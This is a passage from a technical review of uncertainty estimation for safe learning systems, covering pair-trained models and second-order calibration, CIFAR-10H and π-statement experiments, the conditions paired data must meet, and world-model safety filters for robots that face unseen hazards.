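The pair model also underfitted the fast wave, but its reported variance matched its actual squared error both there and where the fit was good. An ordinary calibration test would not have revealed this advantage, because all four methods were close to first-order calibrated. The pair model was overconfident beyond x = 3, where there was almost no training data, and below x = −3 on a second, randomly generated curve. Training on pairs therefore helps detect a poor fit to familiar inputs, but it is not enough by itself to detect unfamiliar inputs.

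### Second-order calibration error

To compare methods with a single number, Johnson and colleagues use the second-order calibration error. Let v̂ be the variance that a method reports for a response, p̂ its predicted probability and p the true probability. The error is

E[ | E[(p − p̂)² | v̂] − v̂ | ].

The inner average is the squared error among cases with the same reported variance. In practice, the researchers sort the cases by reported variance, divide them into 100 equal groups, and average the gap between reported variance and squared error across the groups. They then multiply by the number of possible responses to get a total over all of them.

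On the lake, an ensemble trained on plenty of data predicts zero variance for all five routes. The actual squared error is 0.0133 for each of the four lanes and zero for the shore path, so the ensemble's second-order calibration error is 4 × 0.0133 ≈ 0.053. A calibrated pair model predicts the correct variance for each route, so its second-order calibration error is zero.

A method can have a low error and still fail to distinguish safe routes from dangerous ones. A method that reported the average of the five correct variances, 0.0107, for every route would also have an error of zero. The error measures whether the reported variances have the right size. Checking whether they rank cases correctly requires a separate measure, such as AUROC. The image comparison includes no ranking measure.

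### Photographs with more than 50 labels each

Calculating the error requires the true probabilities, which are rarely available. The CIFAR-10H dataset comes close to providing them. It contains 10,000 small photographs from ten categories, such as cats, dogs and ships, and more than 50 people labelled each photograph. The share of people who chose "cat" for a photograph is a good estimate of the probability that a person would call it a cat.

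Even 50 labels leave some sampling noise, which would inflate the measured error. If 10 of 50 people choose "cat" and the model predicts 0.3, the squared difference is (0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01. The researchers' formula subtracts the part expected from sampling noise, which leaves 0.0067.

The researchers first trained all the models on 50,000 other photographs with three labels each, then on half of CIFAR-10H, and tested them on the other half. They chose each method's settings by how well it predicted the distribution of labels and deliberately did not tune for second-order calibration. As before, the standard methods were given the same labels as the pair model, but as separate examples.

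The researchers also made a harder version of the task with two changes. They split each category into three arbitrary subcategories, such as dog-1, dog-2 and dog-3, and assigned these labels at random in fixed proportions, which adds aleatoric uncertainty. They also rearranged the pixels in the centre of every photograph in the same way. This makes the photographs much harder for image networks to interpret, but it can be undone exactly, so no information is lost and any uncertainty it adds is epistemic.

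The table gives averages over eight training runs. The single network is a simple baseline that treats all variation as epistemic and uses p̂(1 − p̂) as its variance. SNGP is the network whose last layer is an approximate Gaussian process.

| Method | Second-order calibration error, original task | Second-order calibration error, harder task | Reported variance, harder task | Actual squared error, harder task |
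|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.076 | 0.521 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.039 | 0.134 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential network | 0.377 | 0.387 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| SNGP | 0.048 | 0.112 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Epinet | 0.056 | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.163 |
| Pair model | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair model with SNGP | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The two pair models had the lowest errors on both versions, by margins much larger than the variation between training runs. The fairest comparison is between SNGP and the pair model with SNGP, which use the same type of network and both classified 94.9% of the original photographs correctly. Taking the variance from pair predictions instead of from the Gaussian process cut the error from 0.048 to 0.009. The plain pair model was slightly less accurate than the ensemble (93.6% compared with 94.9%).

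The ensemble's results are the most worrying for safety. Its reported variance was 0.014 on both versions of the task, but its squared error rose from 0.053 on the original to 0.148 on the harder version, so it underestimated its squared error by a factor of about four on the first and more than ten on the second. Its first-order calibration error was 0.03 on both, so an engineer who checked only calibration and disagreement would have had no sign that the model did worse on the harder version.

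The evidential network failed for a different reason. When people disagreed about a photograph, its penalty pushed it towards an almost uniform prediction, which gave probability even to categories nobody had chosen. With ten categories, its formula also limits the variance of any one response to 0.25 / 11 ≈ 0.023, so its estimate of its error stays small even when the error is large.

Johnson and colleagues also tested each change separately, with only one training run per method. With the subcategories alone, the error was 0.020 for the ensemble, 0.017 for SNGP and 0.010 for the plain pair model. With the rearranged pixels alone, it was 0.261 for the ensemble, 0.271 for SNGP, 0.056 for the plain pair model and 0.029 for the pair model with SNGP. The pair method's advantage was thus greatest when the model failed to use information that the human labellers had.

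The single network had an error of 0.051 on the rearranged photographs, slightly lower than the plain pair model's. This baseline assumes that uncertainty is epistemic, and nearly all of it was here, because people agree about most of the original photographs. With the subcategories alone, the network's error was 0.540. An engineer could use this simple estimate where experts almost always respond in the same way, but not on the lake, where they choose among several good routes.

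The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the comparison does not cover unfamiliar scenes. In the second stage of training the pair models, the researchers drew two labels at random from at least 50 each time they used a photograph, so each photograph could supply at least 1,225 different pairs. Only the one-dimensional task used exactly two responses per input.

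### True and false statements about π

The third task involves longer responses and is closer to choosing a route. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The training answers were all true but varied in wording and content. They might name the digit, spell it, give the number of letters in its name or say whether it is even. Early digits appeared much more often than late ones, so the model learned the early digits and could only guess at many of the rest.

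The researchers then drew 120 statements about each of the first 3,000 digits, 360,000 in all, and tried several ways of ranking them so that a filter could discard the least reliable:

- the log-probability of the whole statement
- the average log-probability per word or letter
- the number of equivalent statements among 10 or 120 samples about the same digit, known as clustering
- the distance of the cheat-corrected confidence C from 1.

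Log-probability is a poor guide because a true statement can be improbable when there are many other true things to say. The model had learned that the 236th digit is eight, yet it gave the correct answer "Sure, it's spelled with 5 letters" a probability of 0.008. It had not learned the 2,506th digit, but gave the guess "That's an even number" a probability of 0.025. A filter based on log-probability would discard the correct answer before the guess. C is higher for the correct answer, at 0.96 compared with 0.53 for the guess.

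Clustering partly avoids this problem by treating different wordings of the same claim as equivalent. But "It's spelled F O U R" and "It's spelled with 4 letters" are different claims, so a true statement of a rare kind can still end up in a small cluster. Clustering also requires many samples and a way to decide which statements are equivalent. The researchers had an exact lookup table for this, which would rarely exist outside such a test.

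For any share of statements kept, ranking by C produced a rate of false statements similar to or lower than that of the alternatives. When C was below 1, the share of false statements was usually slightly below 1 − C, as the theory predicts. The task suits this bound well because each statement has one fixed probability if true and zero if false, just as experts on the lake take a lane with probability 0.267 or never. The test therefore has no equivalent of the warehouse passage, which experts use at different rates even though it is always safe.

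Statements with C between 1 and 2 were usually correct, while most with extremely large values were false, such as the claim that the name of the 236th digit has eight letters. Most of these were improbable mistakes that the model did not repeat when it predicted the second answer.

If the filter treats a higher C as always better, its strictest settings keep mostly the extreme cases, and the rate of false statements is high. Filtering by |1 − C| removes these cases but also rejects some correct answers. For example, the true statement that the 236th digit is spelled E I G H T had a C of about 1.16, so a 5% limit would discard it. For a robot, the same error would mean needlessly refusing a safe route.

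All the rankings in this test used the same pair-trained model, so the test does not compare C with an ensemble or a Bayesian network. None of the experiments included a detector that learns from accidents, such as the return-variance method that Singi and colleagues tested in mazes.

### Later tests

The margins in the image comparison are large, but they come from the team that proposed the method. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of that comparison and no later test of the pair model against ensembles in navigation. Later papers have extended the idea or tested parts of it.

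*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia et al., 2025) adapts the method to numerical responses, such as a steering angle. It proves that when the pair model is calibrated, the covariance between the two predicted responses equals the variance of the experts' true average response among situations the model cannot tell apart. Suppose an obstacle is hidden from the learner, and experts steer on average 10 degrees left or 10 degrees right depending on where it is. Both cases are equally likely, and individual experts vary around the average with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. The total variance is 100 + 9 = 109, and the covariance is 100, the part due to the hidden obstacle. The paper also applies the method to synthetic data and to measurements from a wind tunnel and an anechoic (echo-absorbing) room.

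Ciosek and colleagues used pairs to correct an existing ensemble instead of training a new model. They trained 20 networks on only 24 examples, so the ensemble's variance had a correlation of just 0.10 with the true variance. A correction fitted to 20,000 pairs raised the correlation to 0.74 and reduced a combined measure of error in the mean and variance from 0.37 to 0.04.

This helps designers who already have an ensemble, but the correction uses only the probability and variance that the ensemble outputs. On the lake, every route has a probability of 0.2 and a variance of zero, so one correction fitted to all the routes together would give each a variance of 0.0107. That is too low for the lanes and too high for the shore path. Fitting a separate correction for each route would give the right values, but is practical only when there are few possible routes.

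Ciosek and colleagues also show that the size of the variance matters as well as the ranking. In their simulated clinic, some patients have a 50% risk that no specialist could refine, while others have a risk of either 12% or 88% that specialists could help to tell apart. Uncorrected variances correctly ranked the second group higher but were too small, so once the clinic required an expected benefit above about 0.06, it stopped referring patients who would have gained from seeing a specialist. A robot that weighs its uncertainty against the burden of asking for help could fail in the same way.

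*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) compared a broad range of methods, including ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation, and found substantial differences in what it calls epistemic calibration. Epistemic calibration is different from second-order calibration. It requires that, among inputs for which a method reports the same distribution of probabilities, the frequency of the event equals the mean of that distribution. An ensemble whose members all give lane 1 a probability of 0.2 meets this requirement, because experts take lane 1 in 20% of episodes. A method could therefore do well on Hoarau's measure and still miss the weak ice.

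## What paired data requires and where the guarantee stops

The bound 1 − C on the chance that experts would never take a route holds only if the designer collects pairs in which both experts face the same hidden state and respond independently. Otherwise, a model can be perfectly calibrated on its pairs and still fail to flag a dangerous lake.

### Sharing the hidden state

With one response per situation, the training loss is the same whether a designer treats the position of the weak ice as part of the situation or as noise in the response. Johnson and colleagues point out that the distinction matters in practice when responses come in pairs. The situation then includes everything the two experts share, and anything that varies separately between them counts as aleatoric.

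If a designer pairs experts from different lakes that look alike, the first route gives no information about the second, so C is 1 for every route and the bound is zero. The bound is correct for pairs that share only a view, but it no longer applies to the ice on a particular lake. Held-out pairs collected in the same way would not reveal the mistake.

The table shows how the method of collection changes the result on the dangerous lake, where each lane has a 25% risk.

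| How the designer collects the pairs | Probability of lane 1 after the first expert takes it | C for lane 1 | C for the shore path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lake, independent experts | 0.267 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Different lakes that look alike | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Same lake, but in half of the pairs the weak ice lands in a random lane again before the second run | 0.233 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Same lake, and a tenth of second experts follow the first one's tracks | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
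| Same lake, and a quarter of second experts who would have used the same lane switch to another safe one | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the bound falls to 14%, well below the true risk. Independence fails in the last two rows. Copying makes the responses agree too often, so the detector rejects even the shore path. On a harmless lake, just over 1% copying would push every route over a 5% limit. Avoidance is more dangerous because it cancels the agreement that would have revealed the ice.

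Using the same person for both runs causes a similar problem. Suppose five drivers work on a harmless lake, and each has a different favourite route and always takes it. Two runs by one driver always match, so C is 0.2 for every route and the detector rejects them all. If the driver is drawn independently at random for each run, C is 1, because personal habit then counts as ordinary variation rather than as part of the situation.

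### Where suitable pairs can come from

A simulator is the easiest source of paired data. The designer saves the complete state, including the hidden parts, and runs the expert from it twice. The designer has to redraw the expert's random choices for the second run, or the expert will repeat its first route.

Ahdritz and colleagues mention two other sources of paired data. In crowdsourcing, several people label the same item. In distillation, a small model learns from a large one that can be queried repeatedly on the same input. An expert program in a simulator resembles the large model because it can also be queried repeatedly. If it also outputs its action probabilities, the designer can record them and measure their variance directly.

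At a physical site, someone has to keep the hazard unchanged for both drivers. Warehouse staff could leave a wet patch on the floor while two drivers pass through separately, provided that the second driver doesn't see the first one's route. But a frozen lake may change between crossings, and a cyclist behind a van will have moved before a second driver arrives. Ahdritz and colleagues note that repeated responses are unavailable for health outcomes, since each outcome occurs once per patient. Ordinary driving logs also lack repeated responses.

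Two drivers could instead watch a recording of the street and each say what they would do. This works only if the recording shows them the cyclist hidden behind the van, perhaps from a camera on the far side. If they see no more than the learner does, the cyclist cannot influence either response.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that collecting pairs for fine-tuning (further training an existing model on a smaller data set) may be easier than changing a large model's architecture. This is plausible for language models, because two people can answer the same question. For robots, how hard it is to collect pairs depends mostly on whether the scene can be repeated.

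### Experts who take the unsafe action

The guarantee concerns routes that experts would never take, so it is of little use for a hazard that experts often fail to avoid. Suppose only some experts on the lake know where the weak ice is, and the others choose among the five routes with equal probability. If half know, an expert drawn at random takes the unsafe lane with probability 0.1 and each safe lane with probability 0.233, and C rises to 0.92. If fewer than about 40% know, every lane passes a 5% limit, although one lane in four is still unsafe.

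If no expert knows about the ice, C is 1 for every route, no matter how many pairs the designer collects. The model then matches the experts' behaviour exactly, including their accidents. To rule this out, the designer needs evidence, obtained separately from the pairs, that the experts can recognise the hazard and do avoid it.

### Calibration over long routes

All the bounds on C assume that the model is calibrated on complete pairs of routes. Johnson and colleagues attribute the extreme values of C in the π experiment to the difficulty of making calibrated predictions over all possible pairs of sequences.

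Small errors can do more harm than extreme ones because they pass unnoticed. C for a route is a product over its steps, so errors in the steps compound. If self-cheating makes the model underestimate each of 16 steps by 2%, the product is too large by a factor of about 1.37. This raises a lane's C from 0.75 to 1.03 and the shore path's from 1 to 1.37. With the limit of 5% on |1 − C|, the detector then accepts the lane and rejects the shore path.

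The test has to compare predicted and actual frequencies for the pair of routes, because a model can be calibrated on each pass separately and still be wrong about the pair. For example, a model might ignore the first route and give each possible second route a probability of 0.2. Each pass would be calibrated by itself, since experts take each route a fifth of the time. But the model would predict that both experts take lane 1 in 4% of episodes, when the true figure is 5.3%.

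Calibration is easier with separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether each expert took lane 1, than with the full list of responses. Johnson and colleagues note that these questions still give the variance for each response, but not the covariances between responses. The question has to be specific enough to separate safe choices from unsafe ones. If the question were whether each expert crossed the lake at all, the answer would be yes with probability 0.8 regardless of where the weak ice was, and C would be 1.

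### Situations unlike training

The guarantee holds on average over situations drawn from the same population as the training data. If a thaw weakens two of the four lanes but leaves the learner's view unchanged, the model's risk estimate for each lane stays at 25%, although the true risk is 50%. If the shore path becomes unsafe for the first time, its C stays at 1. New experts would avoid the path, but the training data contain no pairs that reflect this.

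Correcting the intervals with held-out pairs helps only if those pairs come from the new conditions. Johnson and colleagues develop their theory for independent draws from a fixed population and consider it difficult to extend to a sequence of changing situations.

Foglia and colleagues also give no guarantee for unfamiliar inputs, but they argue that a strong predicted link between the two responses is still a useful warning. Independent responses to a fully specified situation have no such link, so a predicted link must come from something the model has failed to capture. A model can also be wrong about an unfamiliar situation without predicting any link, so the absence of one does not show that the model is right.

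### More than two responses

Ahdritz and colleagues extend pairs to k responses per situation. Their higher-order predictor returns a distribution over possible response probabilities. On the lake, it could report a 25% chance that experts never take lane 1 and a 75% chance that they take it with probability 0.267. The predictor f is higher-order calibrated if, for every situation x,

f(x) = the distribution of p(· | X) over situations X in the same group as x,

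where p(· | X) is the full list of response probabilities in situation X. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty then equals the average entropy of the true response distributions in the group. Its epistemic uncertainty equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of those distributions from their mean.

Nobody observes p directly, so the practical version uses samples. Each set of k responses becomes a histogram, such as 60% lane 1 and 40% shore path. The predictor is kth-order calibrated with error ε if its predicted distribution of histograms lies within ε of the true one in every group. The distance between them is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change needed to turn one distribution into the other. With m possible responses, the higher-order calibration error is then at most

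ε + m / (2√k).

This guarantee is loose for small k. Two distributions can be at most 2 apart on this scale. With five routes, the second term is 1.77 for pairs and still 0.25 for sets of 100.

Moments give more useful results at small k. For yes-or-no responses, a predictor with error ε gives the average of pⁱ to within iε/2, for each i up to k. This can settle the case of the warehouse passage, which experts take with probability 0.1 or 0.9 but never rule out. Pairs allowed for a 39% chance that the passage was forbidden, and triples for 32%. With four responses, a designer can calculate the average of

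(p − 0.1)² · (p − 0.9)²

from the first four moments. The average is zero, and since the expression is never negative, p must always be 0.1 or 0.9. The passage is therefore never forbidden. For a lane on the lake, three responses are enough to establish that experts rule it out in exactly a quarter of episodes. Both results assume exact moments. With estimates from real data, some doubt would remain.

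More responses also narrow the intervals for the true probability. For lane 1, the interval from pairs had a half-width of 0.52 at 95% coverage. Using the fourth moment reduces this to 0.30, but the interval still includes zero, as it should for a lane that may be unsafe.

To build such a predictor, Ahdritz and colleagues start with an ordinary trained model and group inputs that receive similar predictions. They collect sets of k responses in each group and use the observed collection of histograms as the new prediction. Because the order of responses doesn't matter, five routes give 15 possible histograms for pairs and 126 for sets of five. By their formula, keeping the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 2,700 pairs or 18,000 sets of five per group.

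They tested this on CIFAR-10H, the photographs with more than 50 labels each. They trained a classifier on 45,000 other photographs, used half of CIFAR-10H to build the histograms, and tested on the other half. Each of the 100 groups combined a most probable category with one of ten confidence ranges. Estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as k grew, and continued to improve significantly beyond pairs.

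For example, two tosses of a fair coin give a histogram of either 100% one side or 50% each, and the entropy of these histograms averages only 0.5 bits. With ten tosses, the average is 0.92 bits, much closer to the true value of 1 bit.

The photographs with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty were mostly unusual views or close crops that people recognised easily, while those with the highest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurred or ambiguous. A safety detector needs this separation, but the groups were coarse. On the lake, a group that included both lanes and the shore path would give them all the same uncertainty.

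### Steering angles and other continuous responses

The K × K table of pair probabilities has no finite equivalent when the response is a number such as a steering angle. Foglia and colleagues therefore have the network output the mean and variance of a bell curve, first from the input alone and then with a response added to the input. To estimate the covariance, they draw M responses y₁ to y_M from the first prediction and feed each one back:

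covariance ≈ (1/M) Σ yₘ · μ(x | yₘ) − μ(x)²

Here μ(x) is the first predicted mean and μ(x | yₘ) is the mean after the network receives yₘ. If feeding back a response never changes the mean, the covariance is close to zero.

They also prove that if a designer has only one response per input and uses it twice, the covariance equals the total variance, because the product of the two responses is always y². In the steering example, where a hidden obstacle accounts for 100 of a total variance of 109, a model trained on duplicated responses would output 109 and could not separate the obstacle's 100 from the remaining 9.

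An experiment with 1,000 artificial inputs showed the same effect. With two independent responses per input, the covariance was large only outside the training range. With duplicated responses, it also peaked where the data were noisiest.

Laboratory measurements are a natural source of pairs because researchers already repeat them. Foglia and colleagues used wind-tunnel measurements of the forces on a wing section, sampling each ten-second recording twice. They trained the model at four air speeds from 7.3 to 14.1 m/s and tested it at 4.7 m/s. The average covariance rose from 0.0009 to 0.0117, although the second figure varied widely over five runs.

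For drone noise, each recording was split in half, and all the data for one type of propeller was held out. The covariance was 139% higher than in training for a two-bladed propeller at the edge of the training range, and 49% higher for a three-bladed one inside it. Predictions were also less accurate for the two-bladed propeller. Splitting a recording assumes that the halves are independent, so a slow disturbance that affected both would count as epistemic uncertainty.

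In navigation, the covariance can miss serious hazards. Suppose a hidden obstacle lies straight ahead in half of all cases. When it is there, experts steer 10 degrees left or right with equal probability, and when it isn't, they go straight. Their average angle is zero in both cases, so the covariance is zero, even though going straight is unsafe half the time. A pair model with separate categories for left, straight and right would detect the hazard, because the probability of going straight depends on whether the obstacle is there.

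### Epistemic calibration

Hoarau calls a model epistemically calibrated if r = μ, where μ is the mean of the distribution the model reports and r is the actual frequency of "yes" among inputs with that distribution. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which pools all inputs with the same mean. If two groups both have a mean of 50% but different variances, actual frequencies of 40% and 60% could average out to 50% in an ordinary test, but both groups would fail this one.

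Hoarau also states the condition in terms of variance. If φ is a probability drawn from the reported distribution, the average of (r − φ)² must equal v, the variance of that distribution. This seems to test whether the variance is right, but expanding the average gives

E[(r − φ)²] = v + (r − μ)².

The variance v appears on both sides of the condition and cancels, which again leaves r = μ. Suppose a model cannot distinguish the two coins, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. It could report a mean of 0.5 with a variance of 0, 0.04 or 0.16 and pass Hoarau's test in each case, but only 0.16, the variance of the coins' true probabilities, satisfies second-order calibration.

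The same cancellation affects Hoarau's estimator, the expected epistemic calibration error. It groups test cases that receive similar sets of probabilities from the ensemble members. For each group, it finds the gap between the members' average squared distance from the observed frequency and their reported variance, and it averages these gaps across groups. Hoarau proves that the estimate converges to the true error as the numbers of cases, members and groups grow. With small groups, each gap is close to (r − μ)², so an average prediction that is ten percentage points too high contributes about 0.01 however much the members disagree. The number of groups can also grow exponentially with the number of members.

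Hoarau tested the estimator on CIFAR-10 photographs, divided into ten yes-or-no tasks. Dropout and a variant that switches off connections instead of units did well. Random forests (ensembles of decision trees) did worst among the methods the test was designed for. The results show how well the average predictions match frequencies within fine groups.

Under Hoarau's impossibility theorem, the spread in an epistemically calibrated model gives no information about the response beyond what the mean gives. This does not contradict the pair method, which relies on the variance to find danger, because the theorem concerns only a single response. A fair coin and a coin drawn from the biased pair each have a 50% chance of landing heads on a single toss, so knowing the variance would not improve a prediction of one toss. It does improve a prediction of two tosses of the same coin, because the probability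 of two heads is μ² + v, which is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.41 for the other.

A second-order calibrated model also passes Hoarau's test, because its mean is correct in every group with the same reported mean and variance. The reverse does not hold, and checking the variance requires paired data.

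## World models and safety filters when the hazard is unseen

The pair method learns about a hazard from the experts who avoid it. A robot can also predict the result of its own action and check whether that result is safe. Since 2025, several teams have built safety filters that do this with a world model, a network that learns from recorded runs to predict what the robot will observe after an action. The filters work well when the hazard shows up in the observations, but a world model may predict a safe outcome because it never received information about the hazard.

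### How a latent safety filter works

These world models summarise the observations in a latent state, a list of numbers much shorter than a camera image. A latent safety filter checks each action in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the latest observation into the current latent state z.
2. A dynamics model predicts the latent state z′ that the proposed action would lead to.
3. A value function V rates how safe z′ is.
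4. If V(z′) is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a fallback policy picks a different one.

The value function has to look more than one step ahead, because a car can be clear of an obstacle and still be too close to turn away. It builds on a margin function ℓ(z), which is positive for safe states and negative for failures:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

V is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can. If the best available manoeuvre passes through margins of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.2, then V is −0.2, even though the robot is safe now. Reinforcement learning trains V and the fallback policy on runs the world model generates, so this stage of training causes no real accidents.

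The margin function is a classifier trained on recorded steps labeled safe or unsafe. A filter that relies on it alone can avoid only the kinds of failure in that data. Some filters therefore add an uncertainty term, which needs no failure labels and treats an action as unsafe if the world model has too little data to predict its result.

### Treating disagreement as failure

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show why such a term is needed. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered one rectangular region. When the model had to predict what would happen if the car drove into that region, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. The predicted state looked ordinary, so a check for unfamiliar states would have missed the error.

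Their filter, UNISafe, instead measures uncertainty about the step from one state to the next. An ensemble of five or ten small networks predicts the next latent state, and each network outputs a bell curve with its own mean and variance. The filter calculates the uncertainty u by the same subtraction as mutual information, but with Rényi entropy, a variant that has an exact formula for mixtures of bell curves. For two members that predict a single number with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance d apart, the formula becomes

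u = ln(2 / (1 + exp(−d² / 4σ²))).

If the two members' means coincide, u is zero however wide their predicted distributions are. If the means are 1 apart, u is 0.675 for σ = 0.25 but only 0.117 for σ = 1, because the wider distributions overlap much more. The variance of the two means would be 0.25 in both cases. The subtraction therefore removes the aleatoric spread that each member predicts.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold ε for u. In one task, Seo and colleagues took 100 held-out runs, found the value that 5% of the steps in each run exceeded, and used the 96th lowest of these values. In a new run of the same kind, there is then at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of the steps exceed the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar steps but not missed hazards. The filter then replaces the margin with

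min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant. A step with u above ε counts as a failure, and the value function learns to steer away before the robot gets there. If even the fallback action is too uncertain, the robot can stop and ask for human help.

The navigation test used a simulated car that drives at a fixed speed and can only steer. The training data were 1,000 runs that never entered the failure region. The filter recognised 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43%, so its performance depends heavily on calibration. Using the divergence mattered less here, with a balanced accuracy of 94% compared with 93% for the plain variance of the ensemble's means.

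The difference was larger in a simulated manipulation task, where a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The table gives percentages of 1,000 trials.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 |
| Labelled failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 |
| Uncertainty only, trained on successful runs | 71 | 28 | 1 |
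| Labelled failures and variance of means | 54 | 18 | 28 |
| Labelled failures and divergence | 72 | 20 | 8 |

Using the variance of the means led to slightly fewer failures than using the divergence, but it left more than a quarter of the trials unfinished. Training on successes alone reduced failures by about a third, and adding labelled failures to the training data reduced them further.

Seo and colleagues had a real robot arm playing Jenga replay 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. UNISafe prevented more of these collapses than a filter that relied only on labelled failures. The training data for this task contained 720 runs, of which 90 were failures.

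All these tests treat the unfamiliar as dangerous. On the lake, the members of an ensemble trained on the experts' many safe crossings would all predict that the next one is safe, so UNISafe would allow it.

### When the latent state leaves out the hazard

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests safety filters on hazards that a camera cannot show, using two manipulation tasks with a real robot arm.

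In the first task, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and has to lift it before the wax exceeds 72 °C. An ordinary camera hardly shows the temperature, so the robot cannot tell whether it is already violating the safety limit. The researchers call this an estimation gap. With a filter that used only this camera, the arm failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. It lifted the pan every time when the filter also had an infrared camera.

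In the second task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice, and it must not spill any. The camera clearly shows a spill once it happens but doesn't show whether the bottle is full, so the task has a prediction gap. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model assigned a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also had a touch sensor made this mistake only once. The lake has a prediction gap too, because a fall through the ice is obvious only when it is too late to prevent it.

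Kim and colleagues propose measuring an estimation gap by dividing the mutual information between the encoded observation and the safety label by the label's entropy. For the wax, this ratio was 0.22 with the ordinary camera and 0.80 with the infrared one. Accuracy differed much less, at 87% and 97%, because a classifier can score well by predicting the more common label. For the rice, the ratio was 0.96 with the ordinary camera. The measure concerns the current state, so it does not reveal a prediction gap.

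For the wax task, they kept the ordinary camera as the only input but also trained the world model to reconstruct the infrared images. The filter then lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The encoded images still contained little information about the temperature (a share of 0.15), and the filter intervened earlier and less consistently than the one with an infrared camera. The filter learned from the extra training that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but not exactly when to lift it.

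For the rice, the researchers recorded 50 spills and used conformal prediction to set each filter's threshold so that it would let through about 12% of them. Because these recordings were failures, the guarantee limits missed hazards, whereas UNISafe's limits false alarms. The camera-only filter had to reject any action with a predicted risk of 2% or more, compared with 24% for the filter with touch. Both then allowed 14% of spills. Calibration made the camera-only filter as safe as the other, but also made it refuse most harmless actions. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, it allowed the motion in just 18% of trials, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

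### Safe and unsafe states with the same latent

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how much of this caution is unavoidable given the latent state. They group recorded steps into cells with similar latent states and actions. They then calculate the overlap, which is the share of safe steps whose cell also contains an unsafe step.

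Suppose a filter makes one decision per cell and must refuse every recorded unsafe step. It then has to refuse every cell that contains one, including the safe steps there. The share of safe steps it refuses is therefore at least the overlap, and equals the overlap if the filter refuses no other cells.

On the lake, the learner's view is always the same, so each lane forms one cell. If an agent takes the five routes equally often, 60% of its choices are safe lanes, 20% unsafe lanes and 20% the shore path. The overlap is 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%, so a filter that rules out every accident has to block three quarters of the safe choices and allow only the shore path.

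Mootz and colleagues simulated a navigation task in which a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze. Each run has a block in a random place, which is visible in the camera image but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. They compared three encoders: the planner's own, trained without safety labels; the same encoder trained with safety labels as well; and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They calibrated each filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

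| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions due to the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Planner's, with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 48% to 7%.

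The planner's encoder had discarded the block even though it was in the image. The researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was unsafe in one scene and safe in the other. The planner's encoder always put both scenes in the same cell. Its filter still met the 2% target on average because most unsafe actions involved the walls, which it could infer from the ball's position, but its miss rate for the block was 15%.

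A separate encoder can recover information that the planner's encoder discards, but not information missing from the observations. It also needs labels for unsafe actions, which made up 16.8% of the recorded steps here.

### Changes that an ensemble cannot detect

An ensemble may also fail to detect that the environment has changed since training. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this in Push-T, a simulated manipulation task where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a surface. Their world model uses a fixed image encoder and predicts the next latent state from the last three frames. They trained three such predictors and compared 200 runs with otherwise identical runs in which something changed partway through.

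The table shows by how much each change multiplied the error in the block's predicted position, the gap between predicted and observed latent states, and the disagreement among the predictors.

| Change | Position error | Observed latent error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | × 2.79 | × 2.08 | × 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | × 1.45 | × 1.30 | × 1.07 |
| Sudden shove | × 11.2 | × 5.08 | × 1.00 |

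Disagreement decreased on the slippery floor, even though predictions became much worse there. It rose most, by a factor of 1.13, when the researchers changed only the lighting, which had no effect on how the block moved. They also tested disagreement as an alarm with a false alarm rate of 5%. On the slippery floor, the alarm went off in 2% of runs, less often than when nothing had changed.

To find out why, Khan and Šiljak altered the frames that the predictors received. Replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one removes all information about how the block has been moving, but it changed the prediction error by at most a few percent. Replacing them with frames from another run raised the error by 6% to 65%. The predictors therefore used the content of the frames but made little use of the block's motion, which is where the effect of a slippery floor would appear. The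 training data had only one level of friction, so the predictors did not need to use that motion to predict well. Training more varied ensemble members would not help if they all still failed to use it.

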